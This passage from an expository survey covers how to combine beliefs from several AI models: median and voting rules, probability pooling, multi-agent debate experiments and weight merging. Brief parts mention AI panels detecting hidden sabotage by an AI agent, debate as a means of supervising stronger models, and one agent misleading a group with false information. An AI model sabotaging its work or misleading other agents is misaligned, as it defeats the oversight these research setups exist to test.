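The last two conditions matter because they help prevent manipulation. Suppose three members believe that a quantity is 10, 20 and 30. Under averaging, the first member can lower the result from 20 to 10 by reporting −20 instead of 10. Under the median rule, no lower report changes the result. Dietrich and List prove that any rule that nobody can manipulate must meet the last two conditions, so it can't meet all of the other four. Copies of one model usually have no reason to mislead their coordinator, but agents working for different companies might.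 The median also limits the damage when a copy reports an absurd number by mistake.

To show when a group finds the truth, they extend the jury theorem from votes to medians. Suppose each member has a less than 50% chance of overestimating a quantity and a less than 50% chance of underestimating it. For example, a member might guess too low 45% of the time, too high 45% of the time and exactly right 10% of the time. If the members are alike and their errors are independent, the median of a large enough group is almost certainly exact. When this holds for every quantity, the medians also become consistent with one another.

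Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, for much the same reasons that the original jury theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. If members only tend to be competent, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy usually levels off below 100%.

They conclude that the median, "though imperfect, performs reasonably well". To make it consistent, they suggest a premise-based version, which takes the medians of some quantities and calculates the rest from them. If the premises are GDP per worker and the number of workers, GDP is 2,756 billion euros. If the premises are GDP and the number of workers, GDP stays at 2,900 billion euros and GDP per worker is about 111,500 euros. This is reasonable when some quantities clearly determine the others. In a system such as the climate, where many variables affect one another, there may be no good reason to prefer one choice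 of premises over another.

They briefly note that these problems also arise when merging several databases or combining the inputs of several AI agents. Developers already use the median to combine AI agents' inputs. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models give legal consultations, takes the median score from three AI judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't determine the result. On two of the qualities scored, using the average instead would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

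### Why averaging probabilities avoids the problem

Probabilities have to be consistent with each other too, but averaging preserves that consistency. If every copy's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so do their averages, because those laws are about sums, which averaging preserves.

If we treat the three reviewers' "true" as a probability of 1 and "false" as 0, the averages are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for "if p then q" and 1/3 for q. These are coherent, because someone who gave each reviewer's position a probability of 1/3 would hold these probabilities. Majority voting rounds them to 1, 1 and 0, which creates the contradiction. A single copy that held these credences and asserted whatever it thought more likely than not would contradict itself in the same way.

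Extremizing pooled probabilities one claim at a time can also make them inconsistent. Suppose the pooled probabilities are 2/3 for p, 2/3 for "if p then q" and 1/3 for q. Doubling their log-odds gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. But if the first two claims each have a probability of 0.8, they are both true with a probability of at least 0.6, and so q must be at least that probable. Stronger extremizing brings the probabilities closer to the majority's verdicts. A coordinator should therefore extremize the probabilities of complete positions, such as "p is true and q is false", and calculate the probabilities of individual claims from those.

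The guarantee also requires each copy to give coherent probabilities for all the claims, and the coordinator to use the same weights throughout. Even then, the average preserves only some of what the copies agree on. If they all give q a probability of 0.9 given p, the average does too. But if they all treat two claims as independent, the claims may not be independent in the average, as in the earlier example of two lemmas. Suppose two forecasters both think rain and heat are independent. One gives rain 0.2 and heat 0.4, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Their probabilities for both together are 0.08 and 0.48, which average 0.28. But the average probabilities of rain and heat are 0.4 and 0.6, so if the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

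In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List (2013) respond with premise-based pooling. The group first pools the probabilities of basic claims, such as rain and heat. It then combines the pooled probabilities with an estimate of how the claims are related, which can also come from the members. Since both forecasters think rain and heat are independent, the result is 0.24.

Dietrich and List prove that if the basic claims are logically connected in particular ways, and the group has to keep any certainty that all its members share, the pooled probability of each basic claim must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every claim. This is much less restrictive than the corresponding result for yes-or-no judgments, which allows only rules that copy one member. If the claims aren't logically connected, as with rain and heat, and the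 forecasters have independent evidence, a coordinator could use the multiplicative pool for each claim.

Someone still has to decide which claims are basic. Dietrich and List suggest that a claim could count as basic if it isn't built from others with words such as "and" or "or", but they accept that this depends on the choice of language. Premise-based pooling can also override agreement about a claim that isn't basic. Suppose one copy gives a probability of 0.9 to a bug in the parser and 0 to a bug in the cache, while another gives the reverse, and both treat the two bugs as independent. Both copies then give 0.9 to the claim that at least one of the bugs exists. Premise-based pooling gives each bug 0.45, so the probability of at least one bug falls to 1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70.

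Whether 0.70 is better than 0.9 depends on why the copies disagree. If one of them is well informed about both places and we don't know which, the plain average is right and we should keep 0.9. The same reasoning can justify the 0.28 for rain and heat. If one forecaster is right about everything, rain makes it more likely that this forecaster is the one who also gave heat 0.8, so rain is evidence of heat. If each copy could be right about one claim and wrong about the other, premise-based pooling makes more sense.

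### Do panels of language models contradict themselves?

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often panels of language models run into the discursive dilemma. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, mentions that deciding each claim separately can produce an inconsistent set, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Shared errors probably make the dilemma rarer, because a panel of consistent judges can't contradict itself about claims they all agree on. Kohli's nine judges made such similar errors that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. But real models aren't always consistent, especially when separate copies answer related questions, so a panel can also inherit contradictions from its members.

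A study could test whether contradictions come from the individual copies or from the voting. It would ask each copy about p, "if p then q" and q together, discard the copies that contradict themselves, and then take a majority vote on each claim. Any remaining contradiction would come from the voting. This test needs no answer key, unlike a test of accuracy or calibration, so developers could run it on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

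## Does discussion bring models closer to the truth?

Pooling and voting combine finished answers. In a discussion, the models first read one another's reasoning and can revise their answers before voting.

Researchers call the standard form of discussion multi-agent debate, although the agents don't have to take opposite sides. Several agents, usually copies of one model, first answer a question separately. In each later round, every agent sees the question with the latest answers and reasoning, then writes a new answer. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the final one. Suppose five copies calculate the dose of a drug, and three get 40 mg while two misplace a decimal point and get 400 mg. Reading the other calculations could help those two find their mistake, but it could lead one of the other three to copy it.

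Because the debate ends in a vote, a group can beat a single copy even if the discussion achieves nothing. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by also counting the votes before any discussion. They ran five copies of a small model on seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, logic, common sense (two tests) and people's preferences between replies. The average accuracies were:

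| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Discussion made the vote less accurate for both models, and longer discussions lowered accuracy further. But for Qwen, the gap between voting immediately and voting after two rounds comes entirely from the arithmetic test. On the other six tests, the two methods were nearly tied, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, voting immediately stayed 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic. With a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, debate finished within a point of voting on the two tests tried. The evidence that debate lowers accuracy in these experiments is therefore weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help.

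### Why debate can leave beliefs where they were

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. Each time it reads an answer, it adds one to the matching count.

Suppose this agent reads five answers, each of which is right with probability 0.6. Its new belief depends on how many of them are right:

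| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3 to 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4 to 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5 to 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6 to 4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 7 to 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 8 to 2 | 0.8 |

The average of these beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. In general, if the counts add up to S, the belief is p and the agent reads n answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new belief is

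(S × p + n × p) / (S + n) = p.

The same calculation applies in every later round, so the expected belief never changes. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale. A particular debate can still move an agent towards or away from the truth, but over many debates these movements cancel out.

The theorem is about individual agents, but discussion can also make the final vote less accurate. If five copies each have an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of them is right 68.3% of the time. After one round in which every copy reads all five answers, each copy is still right 60% of the time on average, but a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time. The copies have now seen the same answers, so they make the same mistakes more often. A coordinator should therefore keep the answers from before the discussion, and shouldn't treat unanimity afterwards as five independent votes.

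The result assumes that agents count answers but ignore the arguments for them, and that they give every answer the same weight. It also assumes that the answers an agent reads come from agents whose average belief in the right answer equals its own. This last assumption is reasonable for copies with the same prompt. Assuming that agents ignore arguments is much less reasonable, because a copy that reads both dose calculations may be able to see which one misplaces the decimal point.

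Choi and colleagues report that the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost the same from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But the arithmetic results are hard to reconcile with this, because the copies seem to have persuaded one another to abandon correct answers. A single Qwen copy was right 81% of the time and a vote without discussion was right 99% of the time, but the vote after five rounds of discussion was right only 67% of the time.

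### When the right answer gains ground

Debate could help a lot if agents abandoned only their wrong answers. Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any agent that had reached the right answer from changing it, and Qwen's accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Nobody has the key in practice, so they also tried letting agents keep any answer that matched the majority's. This raised the accuracy of ordinary two-round debate from 73% to 76%, which was no better than voting without debate.

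Confidence is another possible guide. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change the counting model so that a confident answer adds more to the count than a hesitant one. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises, as long as confident answers are right more often. In the example with counts of 3 and 2, if right answers count double, the expected belief rises from 0.60 to 0.68 after one round. If agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that wrong answers count double, it falls to 0.51.

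Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report better confidence scores and to use each other's scores. They also started each debate with five answers chosen from ten samples to include as many different answers as possible, rather than with the first five. The share of debates that started with at least one right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

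However, choosing varied answers can increase the share of wrong ones. If eight of ten copies correctly calculate a dose of 40 mg and the other two make different mistakes, the chosen five will include both mistakes and only three right answers, while a random five would include four right answers on average. The method should therefore work better on hard questions, where the right answer is rare, than on easy ones. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary debate tends to help more on harder tests. But the correlation between the variety of the starting answers and the gain from debate was tiny, at 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

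With both changes, debate was more accurate than a plain vote on all eight test sets (two of which are parts of a third) for both models, by about 2.5 points on average. The comparison favours debate somewhat, since the plain vote used five answers from an untrained model. A fairer control started from the same varied answers but trained the model only to pick the best one, without rewarding accurate confidence. It scored lower than debate with both changes, by about two points for Qwen and one point for Llama, so confidence seems to account for at least half of the gain.

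*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models agents that check the arguments as well as count the answers, with each check adding to the counts. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads five answers and adds one more count from its check, which supports the right answer 80% of the time. Its expected belief rises from 0.6 to (3 + 3 + 0.8) / 11, or 0.618. If the check supported the right answer only 60% of the time, the expected belief would stay at 0.6. A check therefore helps only if its probability of supporting the right answer is higher than the agent's existing belief in that answer.

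The gain also shrinks with each round, because each addition makes less difference as the counts grow. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which weakens the final vote. This would explain why debate often does best after one or two rounds and then gets worse.

Liu and colleagues trained models on their own disagreements to improve the check. A model solves a maths problem several times, reads one solution with its most common answer and one with its second most common, then tries again and is rewarded if its new answer is right. After this training, five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were right on 56.7% of problems when they voted without debating and 61.6% after one round of debate, averaged over four sets of problems. After ordinary training on the same kind of problem, the copies scored 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after debate. With the new training, debate helped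 most on competition problems and added only 0.2 points on the easiest of the four sets, where there was less to correct.

In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), Yoa, Sim and colleagues try to reconcile Choi's theorem with a more optimistic one by Hu and colleagues, under which debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a clearly right answer. They propose having one agent answer alone and consult others, one at a time, only when it is unsure. The system treats the agent as unsure if it gave any part of its answer a low probability or gave several possible continuations similar probabilities.

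If the agent is unsure on 30% of questions, the agents it consults have a clearly right answer on half of those, and seeing that answer raises its chance of being right by 20 percentage points, its overall accuracy rises by at least 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 percentage points. The system used about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent, far less than a full debate. But the calculation assumes that consulting an agent without the right answer does no harm on average, and researchers disagree about whether an agent can recognise a good argument and resist a bad one.

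### Groups of different models

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) report the most favourable evidence for discussion in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. They put three small models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a simulated chat room. Each model first answered alone. The three then exchanged messages, usually about seven to fifteen words long, for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on an answer. They couldn't see one another's original answers unless these came up in the chat.

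In each of four studies, the answer the group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' original answers. The table gives the size of the improvement in standard deviations, meaning the average improvement divided by how much it varied between groups:

| Task | Improvement | Did one model alone beat the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the number of disks in a jar (14 photos) | 0.40 | Yes, Gemini |
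| Rate papers that a conference had either rejected or chosen for a talk (100 papers) | 0.25 | Yes, Claude |
| Detect hidden sabotage in records of an AI agent's work (25 cases) | 0.30 | Not clearly |
| Forecast winners at the 2026 World Cup (44 events) | 0.29 | Yes, Gemini |

In the jar study, the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5 after discussion. Showing the models one another's numbers without letting them talk reduced it less, so the messages themselves helped. In the first three studies, the models answered again in private after the discussion, and the improvement remained.

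The World Cup forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. That is impressive because the models couldn't search the web and their training data ended before the tournament draw. But the study covered only 44 events, too few to reliably detect a modest difference in accuracy.

Part of the improvement might come from greater confidence rather than insight. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues compared the groups with plain averages, which tend to be underconfident when the models have different information. An average pushed away from 50% would have been a harder test. Every case in the sabotage analysis involved real sabotage, so any rise in suspicion improved the score, although the groups didn't become suspicious of the study's 25 harmless cases. At the World Cup, the market's favourite won 35 of the 44 events, so greater confidence in favourites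 could also have helped.

In the first two studies, the researchers also formed groups of three copies of the same model, and talking did not detectably improve these groups' accuracy. In the jar study, it changed the accuracy of the three kinds of clone group by at most 0.14 standard deviations, and not always in the same direction, while an equal number of mixed groups improved by 0.48. For the papers, clone groups changed by at most 0.10 and mixed groups improved by 0.26. The result for the papers is weaker because it covers only 20 papers and the mixed groups gained less. Still, both results fit Choi's theorem, which applies most directly to copies.

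A group of clones can still be the better choice. Groups of three Geminis estimated the disks more accurately than the mixed groups did, because Gemini was better at this task. But Gemini was the least accurate at spotting sabotage. Discussion among different models, like voting, therefore makes most sense when nobody knows which model is best.

### Discussion among judges

In another form of debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers have proposed this as a way for people or weaker models to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

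Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. They started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers didn't help.

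Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title makes the comparison sound worse for AI than it is, since GPT-5.2 and Claude were still far more accurate than the human judges. Both models had probably learned many of the facts already, so the debate gave them less new information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, which would also explain why copies given the same documents gain so little from discussion.

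They then had panels of judges discuss the debates they had read. Discussion did not further improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. On the AI panels, the researchers prompted some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% on panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

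The harm came from judges giving in to the majority. In the panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In the panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Those panels also had different personas, so the improvement may not be due to the different models alone. And since the researchers planted the beliefs, some judges who switched may only have stopped playing a role.

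Discussion can reduce accuracy even when the models are different. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), models with up to 14 billion parameters judged whether solutions to maths, science and common-sense problems were correct. The best judge working alone was right 89.55% of the time. When three judges criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, accuracy fell in every arrangement tested, both with different models and with copies of the same one. The judges already had the correct answer to compare with each solution, so discussion probably gave them little new information and many opportunities to raise mistaken objections.

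### What gets lost on the way to agreement

Agents can also reach agreement by dropping the facts that made the question difficult. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories about public issues. They used GPT-5 to split the background of each case into facts and mark as critical those whose omission could change someone's judgment. Human annotators agreed with these labels about 77% of the time. The researchers gave each agent some of the facts, told it to start from either yes or no, and had the agents discuss the question for three rounds.

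The agents' first statements together contained nearly all of the critical facts. By the third round, 22 to 72% of these facts were missing, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. GPT-4.1 did worst. On the news stories, its groups lost 68% of the critical facts when every agent could read every message, but only 19% when the agents rewrote their statements three times without seeing the others'. So most of the loss came from the interaction rather than from repeated rewriting.

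A fact counts as lost here when no agent's latest statement contains it, even if an agent could still find it in its context window. Some loss is also normal in any summary. But the surviving facts tended to be more general than the lost ones, and GPT-5 judged that they would give a misleading picture of the original issue in about 60% of cases, up from about a third after the first round.

Wan and colleagues also had groups of models discuss moral cases on which people mostly agreed, using only cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups got 19.2% of these wrong. This probably overstates the harm from discussion, because the single model might also have got some of them wrong on a second try.

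As the facts disappeared, the agents' positions converged. In 59 to 76% of cases, the majority's final position matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because the researchers assigned the opening positions and an agent that stops playing its part will tend to return to the model's own view. We would also expect a group that had pooled all the facts to agree with what the model concludes from them. The match is more worrying when the critical facts have been lost, because the group may then be repeating the model's first impression.

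Neither of two simple remedies solved the problem. Telling the agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but hardly affected how many facts they retained. Mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 preserved 60% of the critical facts on the news stories, compared with 36% for a mixture of three GPT models. However, all-Gemini and all-Qwen groups retained 65% and 72% when every agent could read everything, so the advantage may come from including those models rather than from variety.

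The loss of facts also makes groups easier to mislead. In another test, one agent received false information about a news story while the others had true but partial information. The false claims appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final statements. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these claims as false when it could read the complete story. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared list of evidence outside the conversation, so agents can check a conclusion against it. The list would need to include sources as well as claims, or false claims would end up on it too.

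### Questions with no answer key

Moral and political questions usually have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy or calibration. Without one, developers can't train agents to give more weight to confident answers that turn out right, and a group that converges may look as if it has solved the problem even if it hasn't.

Agreement after a discussion doesn't necessarily show that one side had the better argument. Suppose a group in Choi's counting model starts evenly divided on whether a city should ban cars from its centre. The expected belief stays at 0.5, but a single discussion will usually drift towards yes or no because the agents count one another's early answers as evidence, and the same group could have drifted the other way. Wan and colleagues point to a different danger, that the group will drift towards whatever the model already favoured.

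Rerunning the discussion can help tell these apart. If it ends in yes half the time and no the other half, the outcome is mostly chance. If it always ends in yes, however the coordinator assigns the opening positions and the facts, the cause may be the model's training or the strength of the arguments for yes. Repeating the discussion with models from other developers would test whether training is the cause, although models trained on similar text could share a leaning.

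Agents should sometimes converge. For example, if one opposes the ban because it thinks ambulances couldn't enter the area, and another points out that the plan exempts them, the first should reconsider. But two agents that agree the ban would cut pollution and hurt some shopkeepers may still disagree about how much each effect matters. More discussion might lead both to support the ban without giving either a reason to change its priorities. The coordinator can ask each agent that changes its position which fact or argument changed its mind, and check whether the others had overlooked it too. The agent's explanation may not be the real cause, but an agent that can't name anything new has given the coordinator no reason to prefer its later answer.

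For such questions, a coordinator can use discussion to collect facts and objections, but should record each agent's position before the discussion starts. The final report can then say how the agents were divided, which disagreements were about facts, and which remained after everyone had the same facts. If someone has to choose a policy, they can take a vote, as long as they don't present the result as a finding about which view is true.

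## What happens to beliefs when model weights are averaged?

Pooling, voting and discussion all leave the models separate. Weight merging combines the weights of two or more models (the parents) into one new set. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one parent, while an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much. Models with different training may hold conflicting beliefs, and merging settles the conflict without anyone seeing the parents' credences or choosing a pooling rule.

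### How merging works

The simplest method is plain averaging, so a weight of 0.8 in one parent and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.6 in the merged model. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues studied averages of several fine-tuned (further trained) versions of one model, which they called model soups. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the two soup recipes. A uniform soup averages every version. A greedy soup adds one version at a time and keeps it only if the average then does better on held-out questions. The greedy recipe worked better because some versions make the merged model worse.

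Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in a 2023 paper. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the model it started from. To merge several models with the same starting point, we add up their task vectors, multiply the sum by a number λ, and add the result to the starting weights. With two models, λ = 1/2 gives the plain average of their weights, and λ = 1 applies both changes in full.

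Changes from different parents can cancel out when they have opposite signs, and many small changes contribute little except interference. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES, also in 2023, to deal with both problems. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, give the steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, set all but the largest changes to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
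3. Average only the changes that have the elected sign.

Here is an example with four weights and two parents, where trimming removes the smallest change in each task vector:

| Weight | Change in A | Change in B | Plain average | Sum | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.60 | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.50 | −0.245 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
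| 4 | −0.30 | +0.02 | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

At weight 2, the parents' changes have opposite signs, and TIES drops B's change completely. This is more like a vote than an average, with larger changes counting for more. But the vote is held weight by weight rather than claim by claim. One fact can depend on many weights, so TIES may keep A's change at one of them and B's at the next.

Song and Zheng report that merging has become a mainstream part of developing language models, and that newer methods increasingly set a different coefficient for each layer. In a typical use, Valero and colleagues wanted models that follow instructions in Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish, although example instructions are scarce in some of these languages. They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on ordinary text in each language, then merged the results with the developers' released instruction-following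 versions. The merged models could follow instructions in the new languages. When a developer releases a better instruction-following version of the same base, only the merging has to be repeated.

### When a merge acts like a pool

A network's logits depend on its weights in a complicated way, but for small changes the relationship is close to a straight line. Suppose the starting model gives a claim log-odds of z. Parent A's task vector raises them by a, and parent B's raises them by b. If the effects are linear, half of each task vector has half of each effect, so the merged model's log-odds are

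z + (a + b)/2 = ((z + a) + (z + b)) / 2.

The right-hand side is the average of the parents' log-odds, which is the geometric pool. So near the starting point, averaging the weights approximates geometrically pooling the parents' answers to every question at once.

Adding both task vectors in full gives a different pool:

z + a + b = (z + a) + (z + b) − z.

This is the same rule that suits copies with a common prior and independent evidence. Here the starting model supplies the prior. An engineer who chooses λ is therefore also roughly choosing how independent to assume the parents' training was. If both parents trained on the same documents, λ = 1 counts those documents twice.

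Logits stop changing linearly with the weights once the weights move far enough. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) started from the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B and added multiples (λ) of the task vector that turns it into the instruction-tuned version. The tuned model (λ = 1) was right on 39.8% of MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Accuracy fell to 32.5% at λ = 1.4 and to 11.6% at λ = 2, barely above guessing. If the logits had kept changing linearly, λ = 2 should have left most of the tuned model's answers unchanged, because that model was already far more confident than the base.

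Song and Zheng give a bound that helps explain why the parents need to be close together. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. The average's loss can exceed the mean of the parents' losses by at most

(L / 8) × d²,

where d is the distance between the parents' weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling the distance quadruples the possible damage. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay close to it, and so to each other.

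Even where the approximation holds, averaging dilutes whatever only one parent has learned. Suppose one of eight models gives a claim a probability of 0.99 after specialised training, and the other seven know nothing about it and give it 0.5. Averaging their log-odds gives a probability of only 0.64. *MAGIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same shrinkage in the weights. The average of several task vectors is never longer than their average length, and is usually much shorter. Researchers find that the vectors for different tasks are roughly perpendicular, and the average of eight perpendicular vectors of equal length is about a third as long as each of them.

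The parents may also have unequal influence for bad reasons. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on eight classification tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold, so that each training step changed the weights more, made the task vectors five to seven times as long. If we add two perpendicular task vectors, one five times as long as the other, the sum has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer one (1 would mean the same direction) and only 0.20 with the shorter one. Where both vectors affect the same answer, the longer one will usually determine it. A high learning rate isn't evidence that a model's beliefs are correct, so no sensible pooling rule would give the model more weight for it.

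In experiments by Yoshida and colleagues, a single parent with a long task vector damaged a merge of eight. WUDI, a recent merging method, normally kept 93.9% of the parents' accuracy, but only 52.6% when one vector was long. The researchers recommend shrinking the long vector to match the others, because stretching the short ones moves them out of the region where merging works. Shrinking can lower the parent's accuracy, so they briefly retrained it to reproduce the outputs it gave before shrinking. WUDI then kept 93.2% of the parents' accuracy.

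### Two networks that agree but can't be averaged

Averaging can fail completely when the parents don't share a starting point, even if they agree about everything. Let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and consider a tiny network that computes

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x).

For x = 3 this is 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3 = −3, so the network always returns x. It has two hidden units, each with an input weight and an output weight. Swapping the units changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes:

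| Network | Unit 1: input, output | Unit 2: input, output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| Units swapped | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of the weights | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The averaged network returns 0 for every input. The output also starts to shrink well before the midpoint. A network a fraction t of the way from one to the other returns (1 − 2t)² × x, so a quarter of the way along it returns only x/4.

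Suppose the result is the log-odds of some claim, and x is 3. Both parents give the claim a probability of 0.95, but the merged network gives it 0.5. Linear and geometric pools would both return 0.95 because they preserve unanimity. Weight averaging doesn't preserve it, and the merged network shows no sign that its parents were confident.

Networks that start training from different random weights end up with their hidden units in unrelated orders, so averaging them mixes units that do different jobs. Even ten units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and layers in real models have thousands. Fine-tuning mostly leaves each unit with the job it had in the starting model, which is why merging works for models with a shared origin. Engineers can also try to match up the units before averaging, but Song and Zheng note that the merged network's internal signals can still have the wrong strength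 and need rescaling. Plain averaging also requires models with the same architecture, which rules it out for most pairs of models from different developers.

A shared origin doesn't guarantee a good merge, either. In *Error-Subspace Calibration for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Cho, Cho and Yun, 2026), eight versions of a CLIP model, each fine-tuned for one task, were right 90.5% of the time on their own tasks, compared with 48.1% for the model they started from. Adding up their task vectors with a suitable λ gave one model with 69.1% accuracy, and WUDI reached 84.9%. Cho and colleagues then trained small correction modules to make the 69.1% merge's internal signals resemble each specialist's, using 64 unlabelled images per task. This raised accuracy to 87.5%. But each task has its own modules, so choosing the right ones requires knowing which task an image belongs to.

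### Training a model on pooled answers

Engineers can also turn an ensemble into one model without averaging weights. They put many questions to the original models (the teachers), pool the answers, and train a new model (the student) to give the pooled probabilities. This is a form of knowledge distillation, a technique that Hinton and colleagues described in 2015.

Distillation works for the swapped networks. Both teachers return x, so the student learns to return x, however each teacher arranges its units. The teachers can have different architectures and come from different developers. The engineer also chooses the pooling rule explicitly and can recalibrate the pooled probabilities before training the student on them.

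If nobody chooses a rule, the training method may choose one. The usual penalty for a student that answers q when a teacher answers p is

−p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

For a given q, the penalty is a linear function of p. Training on two teachers in turn therefore has the same effect as training on the average of their probabilities, which is the linear pool. Because the penalty is a proper scoring rule, the student minimizes it by matching that average. To get a geometric pool, the engineer has to average the teachers' logits before training the student.

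Distillation's main drawback is that it needs further training and a large set of representative questions, whereas a plain merge needs only the weights and a few minutes of arithmetic. The student may also answer differently from its teachers on questions unlike those it trained on.

Instead of computing a single merged model, the method in *ReForge* (2026) can draw ten from a distribution of plausible merges and average their output probabilities. This gave a better balance of accuracy and calibration than adding random noise to one merged model. However, each question then needs ten runs, which loses the main saving in compute from merging.

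### Which belief survives a contradiction?

Suppose a model thinks a company's head office is in Cairo. One engineer fine-tunes it on documents that put the office in Oslo, and another fine-tunes the same model on documents that put it in Lima. The linear approximation predicts what a merge of the two would answer:

| | Oslo | Lima | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
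| Parent A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Parent B | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Average of the weights | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Both task vectors in full | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Averaging brings back the original answer, which both parents had learned to reject. Each correction loses half its strength, and the weakened corrections can't overcome the starting model's belief. Adding the task vectors at full strength preserves both corrections and produces a tie. In practice, a small difference in how long or how hard each engineer trained the model would break the tie.

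Few experiments seem to have tested this prediction directly. Most of the relevant ones test what happens to something that only one parent model has learned.

In an early example, *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) trained several versions of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Each version also learned an artificial rule from reviews containing made-up tokens. One rule, for instance, depended on which of two tokens came first. Averaging two versions with different rules preserved the ability to judge reviews but mostly erased both rules. If both versions had learned the same rule, it survived with a small loss. An average of six versions with different rules scored near chance on all six rules, and judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the original versions did.

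Some of these rules contradict each other. For example, one goes by the first token and another by the last, so they give opposite labels to any review that contains one of each token. But rules that didn't conflict disappeared as well, so dilution explains the result at least as well as contradiction does. When Zaman and colleagues instead trained one model on all the data, it kept all but a few of the rules. Merging models is therefore a poor substitute for sharing their training data.

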